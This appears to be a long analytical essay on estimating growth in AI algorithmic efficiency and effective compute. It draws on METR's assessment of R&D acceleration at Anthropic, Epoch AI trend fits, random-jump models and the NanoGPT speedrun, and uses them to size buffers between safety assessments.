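| History of algorithmic efficiency in pre-training | The yearly gain, without working backwards from benchmark scores |
| History of algorithmic efficiency in reinforcement learning | Whether the informal 3× a year for post-training is about right |
| Training compute in each area | Which FLOP count each multiplier applies to |
| Improvements in data efficiency | How much of the progress comes from data |
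| Improvements in compute utilisation | Whether anyone is counting faster hardware use as algorithmic progress |
| Benchmark scores and capability index for unreleased models | How far the internal frontier is ahead of the public one |

METR also saw records that attribute progress to particular staff, and it carried out about 15 interviews. So Anthropic keeps separate histories for pre-training and reinforcement learning, which are the hardest parts to separate in public estimates. These histories may still be inaccurate, because they presumably depend on ladders, a choice of baseline and some extrapolation, and a company could make the same mistake every year.

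The public cannot see the figures. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the detailed description of the data. In a few cases, Anthropic had withheld information from METR because it judged the information too sensitive to share. METR could still publish its overall conclusion that capabilities were improving at about twice their earlier rate, but the evidence it could cite publicly was mainly scores on Anthropic's capability index.

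Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason has some force, because competitors could use a list of compute multipliers and their sizes to decide which ideas to copy first. It is a weaker reason for withholding a total, such as the ratio of two models' effective compute with its margin of error, which would reveal much less about how the company achieved it.

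Anthropic has given a similar reason for saying little about individual advances. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the unusually large jump in capability with Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the company as attributing the gains it could identify to human research. Anthropic considered the details "research-sensitive" and gave more of them only to external reviewers. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the jump came from one large multiplier or many small ones, or how much extra compute contributed.

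Outsiders also cannot check the more basic parts of the measurement. Anthropic has not published its baseline recipe, the weights it gave to coding and science, the range of its ladders or how well they predicted its large runs. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it disclosed only that the model was below the 4× trigger. With a typical error factor of 1.5, the chance that the model had really passed the trigger would be 4% if the measured ratio was 2×, and nearly half if it was 3.9×.

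## Checking whether progress has sped up

A yearly gain fitted to past models is an average over the years it covers. If progress has recently sped up, that average is too low for the next six months. Suppose a developer's effective compute grows 11× a year for 18 months, then twice as fast on a logarithmic scale for six months. The average over the two years is about 20× a year, which predicts growth of 4.5× by the next six-monthly test. If the recent rate continues, effective compute will instead grow 11× by then, and a sixfold buffer that covers the predicted growth will be too small.

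### Fitting one line and two lines

Steady exponential growth in effective compute should appear as a roughly straight line on a capability index, which allows a simple test for a speed-up. The analyst fits one line to all the models, then picks a date, called the breakpoint, and fits a separate line on each side of it. The estimated speed-up is the slope after the breakpoint divided by the slope before it.

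Epoch AI's scores for Anthropic's public models are a convenient example. Twelve models, from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, set a new company record on the ECI. A single line fitted to their scores rises 14.7 points a year. The table shows the results of fitting two lines instead.

| Last model before the breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
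|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 14.4 | 18.8 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 13.4 | 18.9 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 13.2 | 18.5 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 13.4 | 17.4 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, leaving out Fable 5 | 13.2 | 14.3 | 1.1 |

The choice of breakpoint hardly matters here, but one model does. Without Fable 5, most of the speed-up disappears.

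Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so a better fit proves little by itself. With the September 2025 breakpoint, the second line cuts the sum of squared errors by about a third. If progress had followed a single line, random scatter would produce an improvement that large about one time in five. That figure assumes the analyst chose the breakpoint in advance. If the analyst instead tried several dates and kept the best, chance would produce an improvement that large more often.

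The later slope is much less certain than the earlier one because it covers only six and a half months. Its standard error is 4.5 points a year, compared with 0.8. A developer watching for acceleration will always have this problem, since the newest stretch of data is the shortest. If growth doubled from 13 points a year to 26, a model released three months later would be only about 3 points above the old line, and Fable 5's score has an interval of roughly 3 points in either direction. The developer would need several more models to be confident that growth had sped up, and by then a six-monthly test might be due.

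### Epoch AI's comparison of eight trends

Progress can speed up at a break between two straight lines, or the trend can curve upwards gradually. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight shapes, from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The researchers fitted each one to four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

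They judged each shape by how well it predicted models released after those used to fit it. For the ECI, they started with models released up to June 2024, fitted every shape, and measured its errors on later releases. They then added one observation and repeated the process. Their main score was the typical error over the following six months. This is a better test than closeness to past data, because a flexible curve can fit old models closely and still predict new ones badly. The six-month window also matches the forecast needed by a developer that tests every six months.

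More frequent releases can also look like faster progress, so the researchers ran the comparison on four versions of the data, two of which use the best score available on each day. The main conclusions stayed the same.

Three of the four measures had sped up. The best predictor across those three was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with reasoning models making a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast. Several curves that steepen over time did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The choice of fit affects forecasts, because a steepening curve implies that the rate will keep rising instead of holding at its new level.

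WeirdML was the only measure that a single line fitted best. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in pace hard to detect. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Progress on a dangerous skill that a computer can't check this way may have sped up less, or not at all.

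The date of the break is uncertain too. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models came out. METR's time horizon showed a smaller acceleration of 40% in October 2024.

### METR's measurements inside Anthropic

Public scores arrive late because a company may use its best models internally for months before releasing them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, reports on the 11-week study described above and also uses scores for unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

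The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. According to METR's summary, as quoted by thezvi, Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the ratio at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these, code-named Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October.

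The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 leaves out uncertainty about how to do the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable choices of method, and that including models from all developers lowered it to 1.4. METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier progress was understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first explanation would weaken the main result, because the earlier rate is the denominator of the ratio. If the true earlier rate were 20% higher than measured, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.6.

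Drawing also on the non-public evidence, METR judges overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most of the METR staff on the project shared this view, with some disagreement.

METR gives reasons the estimate could be too high or too low. The ratio could overstate the speed-up because the AECI concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, and because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index has at times understated real-world effects, so the ratio could also be too low. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from weighing these points properly.

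Anthropic has not disputed the general finding. Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. In the statement quoted by ETV Bharat, he also said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood against its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

In August the company had been more reserved, saying publicly that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this statement with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and thought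 "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Nobody can measure this ratio precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If we take METR's estimate of 1.9 and its interval at face value, the true ratio has roughly a 40% chance of being above 2. Yet Anthropic's threshold for automated research uses a doubling, so whether a company crosses it can depend on which models and dates it includes. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

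### What caused the break

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It also thinks other factors played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

If the contributions are additive, attributing 80% of a doubling to AI means that Anthropic's rate would have risen to 1.2 times its earlier level without AI assistance. The actual rate would then be about 1.7 times (2/1.2) the rate without AI. Under its threshold, Anthropic also compares progress with what it would expect without much help from AI, and on that comparison the same evidence falls short of a doubling.

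Staff estimates are much higher. In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive, double their estimate from a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae. Respondents put little effort into them, and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. If a developer used such a survey to forecast its efficiency multiplier, the forecast would be badly wrong.

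A less dramatic possibility is that Anthropic's models got the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI's, a year later. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of forum comments begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that the industry-wide break of 2024 was really a break for OpenAI, whose slope roughly doubled when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's slope did not change then. It doubled in late 2025, as the ordinary ECI shows, so each company sped up once.

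I̶f that is right, Anthropic's new rate may hold steady, as OpenAI's did, instead of continuing to rise.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet counts against this explanation because it could already reason at length in February 2025, about eight months before the break. However, Anthropic may not have expanded its reinforcement learning until later.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph to allow for a sudden jump with Claude Mythos Preview as well as a change of slope. The later slope was then 1.63 times the earlier one. Delaying the change by ten weeks, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model, made it 1.69. dprkay's own guess is that the rate is now about double but was closer to 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026. The same comment raises the possibility that the break is noise, and notes that people design new benchmarks in response to new models, which could bias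 an index towards straight lines.

These explanations lead to different forecasts, but none supports using the old rate. Even the smaller ratios, from 1.4 to 1.7, would make a noticeable difference over six months.

### What a doubling implies for the efficiency multiplier

Suppose the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate. All of the extra growth must then come from the efficiency multiplier. With training compute growing 4× a year and the multiplier 2.8×, the calculation in base-10 logarithms is:

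- Earlier growth in effective compute: 0.60 + 0.45 = 1.05 a year
- Growth after a doubling: 2 × 1.05 = 2.10 a year
- Part from training compute, unchanged: 0.60
- Part from the multiplier: 2.10 − 0.60 = 1.50, or about 31× a year

The share of growth that comes from efficiency rises from 43% to 71%. On the logarithmic scale, efficiency progress has more than tripled, although capability growth has only doubled, because it has to supply the whole increase. In general, if capability growth speeds up by a factor r, the new yearly gain is:

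new gain = (old gain)^r × (yearly growth of training compute)^(r − 1)

The table applies this to METR's range, starting from either the 2.8× of the scaling-law fit or the 6× from benchmark scores.

| Speed-up in capability growth | New yearly gain, if it was 2.8× | New yearly gain, if it was 6× | Growth in effective compute over six months (2.8× case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8× | 6× | 3.3× |
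| 1.3 | 5.8× | 16× | 4.8× |
| 1.9 | 25× | 105× | 9.9× |
| 2 | 31× | 144× | 11× |
| 3 | 350× | 3,500× | 37× |

The larger numbers look implausible, which is a good reason to distrust the conversion. Both starting rates describe the industry, and Anthropic's own may differ. METR's finding about compute shows only that growth did not speed up, so the rate of 4× a year is still an assumption.

More fundamentally, the calculation assumes that an index point always represents the same proportional increase in compute, and reinforcement learning may have changed that. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute now adds twice as many points as it did with the old methods. The index would then rise twice as fast even if effective compute, measured against the new methods, still grew 11× a year and the multiplier still grew 2.8×. Measured against the old methods, the same progress gives a multiplier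 growing 31× a year. Either figure can be correct, as long as the buffer uses the same baseline.

Ten points near the top of the index may also not take as much extra compute as ten points lower down, because its units come from the difficulty of the benchmarks. To check, a developer would have to measure the effect of compute within a family of models, as Ho, Denain and colleagues did with Llama, but using current methods. Anthropic has not published such a test for the AECI.

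The doubling is also evidence about whether compute limits how fast efficiency can grow. In the model used by Whitfill and colleagues, growth in the multiplier eventually follows growth in compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a twofold speed-up from extra research labour rules out the strongest versions of the view that compute is the bottleneck. Davidson still thinks compute could become limiting later, and that progress might slow sharply if much of it depends on ever larger training runs.

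## Allowing for large and irregular innovations

A developer that knew the current average rate of progress exactly could still be badly wrong about the next six months, because innovations arrive unevenly. Busy and quiet periods largely cancel out over a decade, but a single half-year might contain no important innovation, or the largest one of the decade.

### A model with random jumps

A simple way to allow for large, irregular innovations is to treat each one as a jump that multiplies efficiency at a random time. If the jumps follow a Poisson process, they arrive independently at a fixed average rate, so a recent jump doesn't change the chance of another. With an average of λ jumps a year, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−λt). The total gain over a period is the product of the jumps in it.

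The example below uses the three sizes of compute multiplier that Amodei described. The rates are illustrative and do not come from data.

| Size of gain | Average frequency | Contribution to yearly growth (natural log) | Chance of at least one in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | Twice a year | 2 × ln 1.2 = 0.36 | 63% |
| 2× | Once every two years | ½ × ln 2 = 0.35 | 22% |
| 10× | Once every six years | ⅙ × ln 10 = 0.38 | 8% |

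The contributions add up to 1.09, and e^1.09 is about 3× a year. A smooth trend at that rate gives 1.7× in six months. In the jump model, efficiency grows by no more than 1.7× in about 70% of six-month periods, and doesn't grow at all in about a quarter of them. But 8% of the periods include at least one 10× gain, so a buffer that covers efficiency growth 95% of the time must be at least 10×. The exact figure is 12×, because a small gain often arrives in the same six months as a large one. If training compute also doubles over the same six months, the buffer must be 24×.

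The average rate of progress doesn't show how large a buffer is needed. If progress came only as six 1.2× gains each year, it would average about 3× a year, and a threefold buffer would be enough. The same average could also come from rarer, larger gains, which might require a larger buffer.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme outcomes are rare but much more common than under a bell curve, and large enough to make up a good part of the total. The first example is heavy-tailed over six months. It gives a 10× gain in that time an 8% chance, while a bell curve with the same average and spread on a logarithmic scale would give it about 1%. Real innovations also don't come in three fixed sizes, and one could be larger than 10×.

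The 95% figure depends heavily on the rate of 10× gains, which nobody can measure well. If they came once every twelve years instead of every six, the buffer would shrink from 12× to 4.8×. A decade with exactly one such gain would do little to distinguish these rates, because its probability is 36% at the twelve-year rate and 31% at the six-year rate. A decade is also too short to estimate the average annual gain reliably. With the rates in the table, about one decade in five contains no 10× gain, and an analyst would typically estimate 2× a year from such a decade. After a decade with three 10× gains, the estimate would be about 4× a year.

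### Step sizes in the NanoGPT speedrun

To replace invented rates with real ones, researchers need a record of many innovations, each with a date and a size. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides one of the few such records. Contestants try to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on web text as quickly as possible, using eight H100 chips. The original design had 124 million parameters. In a July note, METR (2026) counts 82 records between May 2024 and April 2026. The first is the 45-minute baseline, and the other 81 together cut the time 33-fold, to under a minute and a half.

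*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024), the contest's own page, lists the times. The first 40 steps, up to October 2025, had these sizes:

| Speed-up from one step | Number of steps |
|---|---|
| 1.4× to 1.5× | 3 |
| 1.2× to 1.4× | 2 |
| 1.1× to 1.2× | 4 |
| 1.05× to 1.1× | 9 |
| 1.02× to 1.05× | 7 |
| Under 1.02× | 15 |

The largest step was 1.47×. The five largest of the 81 steps multiply to 5×, which is 46% of the whole 33× gain on a logarithmic scale. METR found no step above 8% after record 19, so none of the later steps is larger than these five. Progress was therefore uneven, but no step came close to 10×.

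The speedrun still had a half-year of nearly 10×. Its average pace works out to 2.5× per six months, which describes none of these periods well:

| Period | Time at start and end (minutes) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Late May to late November 2024 | 45 to 4.66 | 9.7× |
| Late November 2024 to late May 2025 | 4.66 to 2.98 | 1.6× |
| Late May to late October 2025 (five months) | 2.98 to 2.35 | 1.3× |
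| Late October 2025 to April 2026 | 2.35 to 1.36 | 1.7× |

(The organisers changed the timing rules in early 2025, and the second row corrects for this.)

The jump model fails here because it assumes that innovations arrive at a constant rate, whereas the 9.7× came from twelve modest steps close together. METR (2026) traced where the ideas came from, and its findings suggest why the steps came in a burst. Most of the first 20 records borrowed or adapted techniques that other researchers had already developed. Only one, the Muon optimiser, was invented during the contest, compared with a third of later records. The contestants therefore began with a backlog of known ideas and used it up within months. A company could have a similar burst if it kept an old recipe for its largest model while improvements accumulated in its small experiments.

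A developer sets its buffer in calendar time, and the NanoGPT speedrun record has improved irregularly in calendar time. The record time fell by less than 2% between late January and early July 2025. Then, as *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes, it fell by a fifth in about three months. METR calls progress over the past year "fairly regular", and estimates that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, a figure that barely changed while the record time fell from three minutes to one and a half. But METR based those hours on estimates for each successful change, so a long stretch without records has little effect on them.

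There are good reasons to expect larger steps at the frontier than in the recent speedrun. The rules forbid changes to the training data, which may be a bigger source of gains than model design. They also fix the hardware and the target loss, which keeps the models small. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) finds that savings in FLOP closely track savings in time, so the contest is a reasonable guide to efficiency at small scale. But it does not capture gains that grow with scale. Muon may be one such gain. It was worth 1.26× when contestants introduced it, less than the 1.43× from tuning the learning rate and changing the position encoding, yet developers later adopted it for much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

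The task is also very short. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how a student team tried a couple of dozen ideas before setting a record in May 2026. Several newer optimisers failed because they need more than the speedrun's roughly 1,500 training steps to warm up, and one of them averages over tens of thousands of steps, though they might have helped in a longer run. The team set the record with a small correction to the model's attention layers, which cut the time from 81.8 to 81.2 seconds, or by 0.7%. By then contestants had been tuning every existing part for two years, and djdumpling found it easier to add something new than to replace anything.

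Step sizes also depend on how often someone publishes. A contestant can submit a 0.7% improvement as soon as it works, but a company combines everything it has learned into its next model. If the speedrun had announced results only twice a year, the same work would look like four large jumps.

### The jump with Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is the best-documented recent jump at the frontier. Until then, Anthropic's leading models had followed a nearly straight line on the AECI. The line through eight of them, ending with Claude Opus 4.6 in February, rises 13.6 points a year. Anthropic later calculated that Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above this line, which puts it about five months ahead of the trend (5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years).

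If effective compute normally grows 11× a year, five months of extra progress multiplies it by about 2.8. At the 35× a year that Anthropic once estimated with post-training included, the multiplier is about 4.6. Both figures fall between the medium and large gains in the jump model. At the slower rate, ordinary growth over the two months since Opus 4.6 contributes another factor of 1.5, which brings the total to 4.2×. A developer with a sixfold buffer and a six-month testing interval would have used up most of the buffer in two months.

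These figures are rough. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic reports that the score is uncertain because most of its benchmarks were too easy for the model, and that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could change it. The jump may also have been larger for some dangerous skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, mostly tests of exploiting software flaws, and puts the model around seven months ahead of trend.

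Anthropic describes the gains it could identify as "confidently attributable to human research". It interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that the AI models available at the time had not helped much. This is evidence for a jump in the sense used here, because it traces the improvement to particular advances rather than to faster research overall. But Anthropic was investigating whether AI had accelerated its research, so its answer does not rule out an unusually large increase in training compute.

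More compute is a plausible alternative explanation, because leaked information described the model as part of a new tier larger than Anthropic's Opus models. At the slower rate, a training run 2.8 times larger than the trend would have been enough by itself. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that the model took around 10^27 FLOP, which would be close to the industry-wide trend but could still be above Anthropic's own.

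Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only 1 point above the old line, within the usual error. Opus 4.8 followed in late May, and Anthropic concluded that it did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview either. If a research advance explained everything, Anthropic would probably have used it in these models too, although it may have started training them too early to do so. However, METR concluded in its October study that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, though that conclusion covers a whole year and does not settle what happened with one model. Both explanations are probably partly right.

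A developer chooses the size of its own training runs, so it can anticipate a jump in compute and plan tests for it, but it cannot schedule a research advance. Outsiders usually learn of both at the same time.

Mistaking a jump for a faster trend can be a much larger error. Anthropic fitted two lines to its scores and found that growth had sped up by between 1.86× and 4.3×, depending on where it placed the break. The 4.3× comes from a break at Opus 4.6, after which the line rises 67 points a year. That slope mainly reflects the short time between two releases, because only one new leading model came after the break. Extending the line for six months adds 34 points, as much as the old trend would add in two and a half years. A one-time jump followed by the old trend would add 7 points over the same six months. The two forecasts correspond to about 400× and 3.3× growth in effective compute.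 The best description may be a jump together with a moderately steeper line, as dprkay's analysis of METR's graph found.

### Whether innovations average out

People who expect smooth progress argue that researchers make many small improvements, which average out, and that large ideas take time to spread. The averaging argument holds when the gains are independent and similar in size, because the relative variation in growth then shrinks with the square root of their number. The speedrun fits this after the first half-year, with gains of 1.6×, 1.3× and 1.7× over three periods, and so does Anthropic's straight line up to Opus 4.6.

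But quiet periods are weak evidence against rare large gains. The models on Anthropic's line span roughly two years. If 10× gains come once every six years on average, there is a 72% chance of seeing none in two years, so the jump model also predicts a smooth line. Rejecting that rate with 95% confidence would take 18 years without a 10× gain, and only 14 have passed since AlexNet.

Gradual adoption would help more. Suppose developers take two years to get the full benefit of a 10× idea, at an even pace on a logarithmic scale. Each six months then brings a 1.8× gain, and the buffer needed for 95% coverage falls from 12× to about 4.5×. The gains from the transformer may have arrived this way. Its advantage over the older design grows with scale, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* stresses, and developers needed years to build larger models.

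Other innovations spread faster. In the speedrun, contestants introduced Muon on 4 October 2024, improved it a week later and spread its extra work across the chips a week after that. Adoption was gradual, but the three steps multiplied to 1.6× in only two weeks. Several companies had reasoning models within months of o1. A single company may also adopt many changes at once when it trains a new flagship, and Mythos Preview came only two months after its predecessor. Gradual adoption therefore supports a smooth industry average more than a smooth path at one developer, and a buffer has to cover the developer's path.

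Past gains give a rough idea of how often large ones occur. Since 2012 there have been two reasonable candidates for a 10× gain, the transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024. Both are debatable because the size of the gain varies with scale or task. Two events in 14 years averages one every seven years, which is close to the illustrative rate. But with so few events, the 90% interval runs from one every 2 years to one every 39 years.

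| Average time between 10× gains | Chance of at least one in six months | Efficiency growth to allow for, with 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 39 years | 1% | 3.5× |
| 6 years (the example) | 8% | 12× |
| 2.2 years | 20% | 21× |

The table keeps the rates of the smaller gains fixed and assumes that developers adopt each 10× gain immediately. If adoption took longer, the last two figures would be lower.

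## Combining the errors into a range for growth between assessments

A developer has to combine these uncertainties into one range for how much its effective compute might grow before the next assessment. A common shortcut is to multiply best guesses. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, uses 1.5× a year for better hardware, 2.5× for growing investment and 3× for algorithms. The product is 11.25× a year, which the paper rounds down to 10× to be conservative, equivalent to 3.2× over six months. Rounding down helps avoid exaggerating progress, but a buffer should err toward overestimating it. Multiplying best guesses also doesn't show how much larger the growth could be.

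A range is better only if it is wide enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute grows about 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency roughly 2× to 6×, which together give 3.2× to 5.5× over six months. Its range for algorithmic efficiency closely matches the interval in the first version of the scaling-law paper by Ho and colleagues, which left out uncertainty about the equation. The published version's interval of 1.5× to 64× would give 2.7× to 18× over the same period.

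A fuller calculation has five steps:

1. Choose the time until the next assessment.
2. Choose a probability distribution for the yearly gain in efficiency.
3. Add the growth in training compute.
4. Add the level error in today's measurement.
5. Read off the percentile that the buffer should cover.

Choosing the distribution takes the most judgement, because the published estimates disagree and measure different things.

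### Pooling the published estimates

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, scaling-law fit | 2.8× | 1.5× to 64× (90%) | Text prediction, pre-training only, 2012–2023 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1× | 1.8× to 2.6× (sensitivity check) | Selected innovations, relative to an LSTM, 2012–2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 1.9× to 37× (95%) | Length of software tasks, with some post-training, 2019–2025 |
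| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main estimate | 6× | 1× to 50× (across model families) | Benchmark capability at the frontier, without distilled models |
| The same paper, regression on date and compute | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) | Benchmark capability |
| The same paper, fixed capability | 10× | 2× to 400× (across capability bands) | Catch-up progress |
| Scher, forecast for the next year | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) | Catch-up progress, with distillation and some post-training |
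| Gundlach and colleagues, prices | 3.2× | 1.5× to 6.8× (90%) | Cost of running open-weight models at a fixed science score |
| Amodei's guess | 4× | None given | Innovations inside frontier companies |
| Anthropic's informal estimate | 3× | None given | Post-training only |

Averaging these estimates as if they were repeated measurements of one quantity would understate the uncertainty. Five of them come with an ordinary probability interval. Weighting those five by their precision, as if they were independent, gives 6.9× a year with a 95% interval of 4× to 12×. If training compute grows 4× a year, the 95th percentile for growth over six months is then 6.6×, and a sevenfold buffer would seem safe.

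That precision is false because nearly 80% of the weight goes to two estimates with narrow intervals, and a narrow interval often means that the researchers considered fewer sources of error. One of the two is the regression, which has trouble separating the effects of date and compute. The other is based on the prices of running models and doesn't measure training compute.

The estimates also share errors. Whitfill argues that selection bias affects almost every estimate based on published models, because companies choose how much compute to use after learning how good their methods are. If five studies each have a typical error factor of 2 and their errors are independent, their average has an error factor of 1.36. If half of each study's error variance is shared, the factor is 1.7, and adding more similar studies would not bring it below about 1.6.

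Even studies without errors would produce different rates, because they measure different quantities. Tadepalli converts several results to yearly growth rates in natural logarithms: 1.17 for running prices, 0.99 for the scaling-law fit, and 0.09 for the part of the gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that doesn't depend on scale. The last rate, only 1.09× a year, is compatible with the much higher ones because it excludes the transformer and every other gain that grows with compute. Averaging the three would give about 2.1× a year, but that figure wouldn't estimate any particular quantity.

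A better approach is to discard the estimates that measure the wrong thing, then treat the rest as competing accounts of the true rate and give each a probability. Suppose a developer thinks the true rate for its own frontier models is equally likely to be around 3×, 6× or 20×, each with an error factor of 1.5. The combined distribution has a median of 6.2× and an 80% interval of 2.4× to 25×. Nearly four-fifths of its variance comes from disagreement between the accounts, which averaging would have hidden. The equal probabilities are a judgement, but stating them explicitly lets others dispute them.

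### Ho's judgement as a starting point

In Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter, Anson Ho, who led the work behind several of these estimates, judged progress to be around 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He joked that his answer might change from day to day.

It is still a reasonable prior, meaning a distribution to start from before adding one's own evidence. It includes most of the central estimates in the table, and it comes from someone who knows the faults of those estimates. A result from Ho, Denain and colleagues also gives it some support. They compared models trained with about the same amount of compute and found that capability typically rose by 0.4 units a year. With their average value for the effect of compute, that is equivalent to about 11× a year, although results at different compute levels ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units.

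Ho also gives a reason to doubt a rate of 10× a year. OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate would imply a million-fold efficiency gain between two models with fairly similar designs. Ho attributes much of the gain to better data and scale-dependent innovations.

The 10× covers better data and post-training, so multiplying it by Anthropic's 3× for post-training would count post-training gains twice and raise the median growth over six months from 6.3× to 11×. The 10× also applies to training compute that includes post-training, so a developer has to count the FLOP used for reinforcement learning when calculating its compute growth. It measures growth in the efficiency multiplier alone, whereas the 10× in *From AGI to ASI* measures growth in effective compute.

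A developer may have reasons to shift the range. The 10× may be somewhat high for a company pushing the frontier, because Ho defines progress as a fall in the compute needed for a given capability, and such a company gains less from distillation. On the other hand, Ho wrote before METR reported that Anthropic's progress had become about twice as fast.

### The formula

Let R be the true effective compute at the next assessment, divided by the effective compute the developer has recorded today. Then:

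ln R = e + t × (a + c)

Here t is the time between assessments in years, a is the natural logarithm of the yearly efficiency gain, and c is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth in training compute. The level error e is the logarithm of the ratio of today's true effective compute to the recorded value. The formula includes e because growth starts from the true level, which the developer doesn't know exactly.

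If the measurement is as likely to be too high as too low, e averages zero. The mean and variance of ln R are then:

mean = t × (m_a + m_c)

variance = t² × (s_a² + s_c² + 2ρ s_a s_c) + s_e²

The m terms are means and the s terms are standard deviations. The correlation ρ is positive if a and c tend to be too high together, and negative if one tends to be too high when the other is too low. The formula assumes that the level error is independent of the other two errors.

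The time is squared because the developer doesn't know the rate, but assumes it is constant over the interval. Doubling the interval therefore doubles the standard deviation from rate error. The level error doesn't depend on time.

If ln R follows a bell curve, the median of R is e^mean and the 95th percentile is e^(mean + 1.645 × standard deviation), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and the mean and standard deviation are those of ln R. To get a standard deviation from a published interval, the developer divides the upper end by the lower end, takes the natural logarithm of the result, and divides that by 2.56 for an 80% interval, 3.29 for a 90% interval or 3.92 for a 95% interval. The conversion is needed because the table mixes all three kinds of interval.

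### Six months, worked through

Suppose a developer tests every six months, so t is 0.5, and plans to increase its training compute by 4× a year. If it also assumes a fixed efficiency gain of 3× a year, its estimate of effective compute growth between tests is the square root of 12, or about 3.5×, with no range.

Ho's judgement replaces the 3× with a distribution. The mean of a is ln 10, or 2.30. Because 10 is exactly the geometric middle of 2 and 50, a bell curve on the logarithmic scale fits the interval without any adjustment. Its standard deviation is ln(50/2)/2.56, or 1.26. The planned compute growth contributes ln 4, or 1.39, with no uncertainty for now. The calculation is:

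- Mean: 0.5 × (2.30 + 1.39) = 1.84, so the median is 6.3×
- Standard deviation: 0.5 × 1.26 = 0.63
- 95th percentile: 1.84 + 1.645 × 0.63 = 2.88, or about 18×

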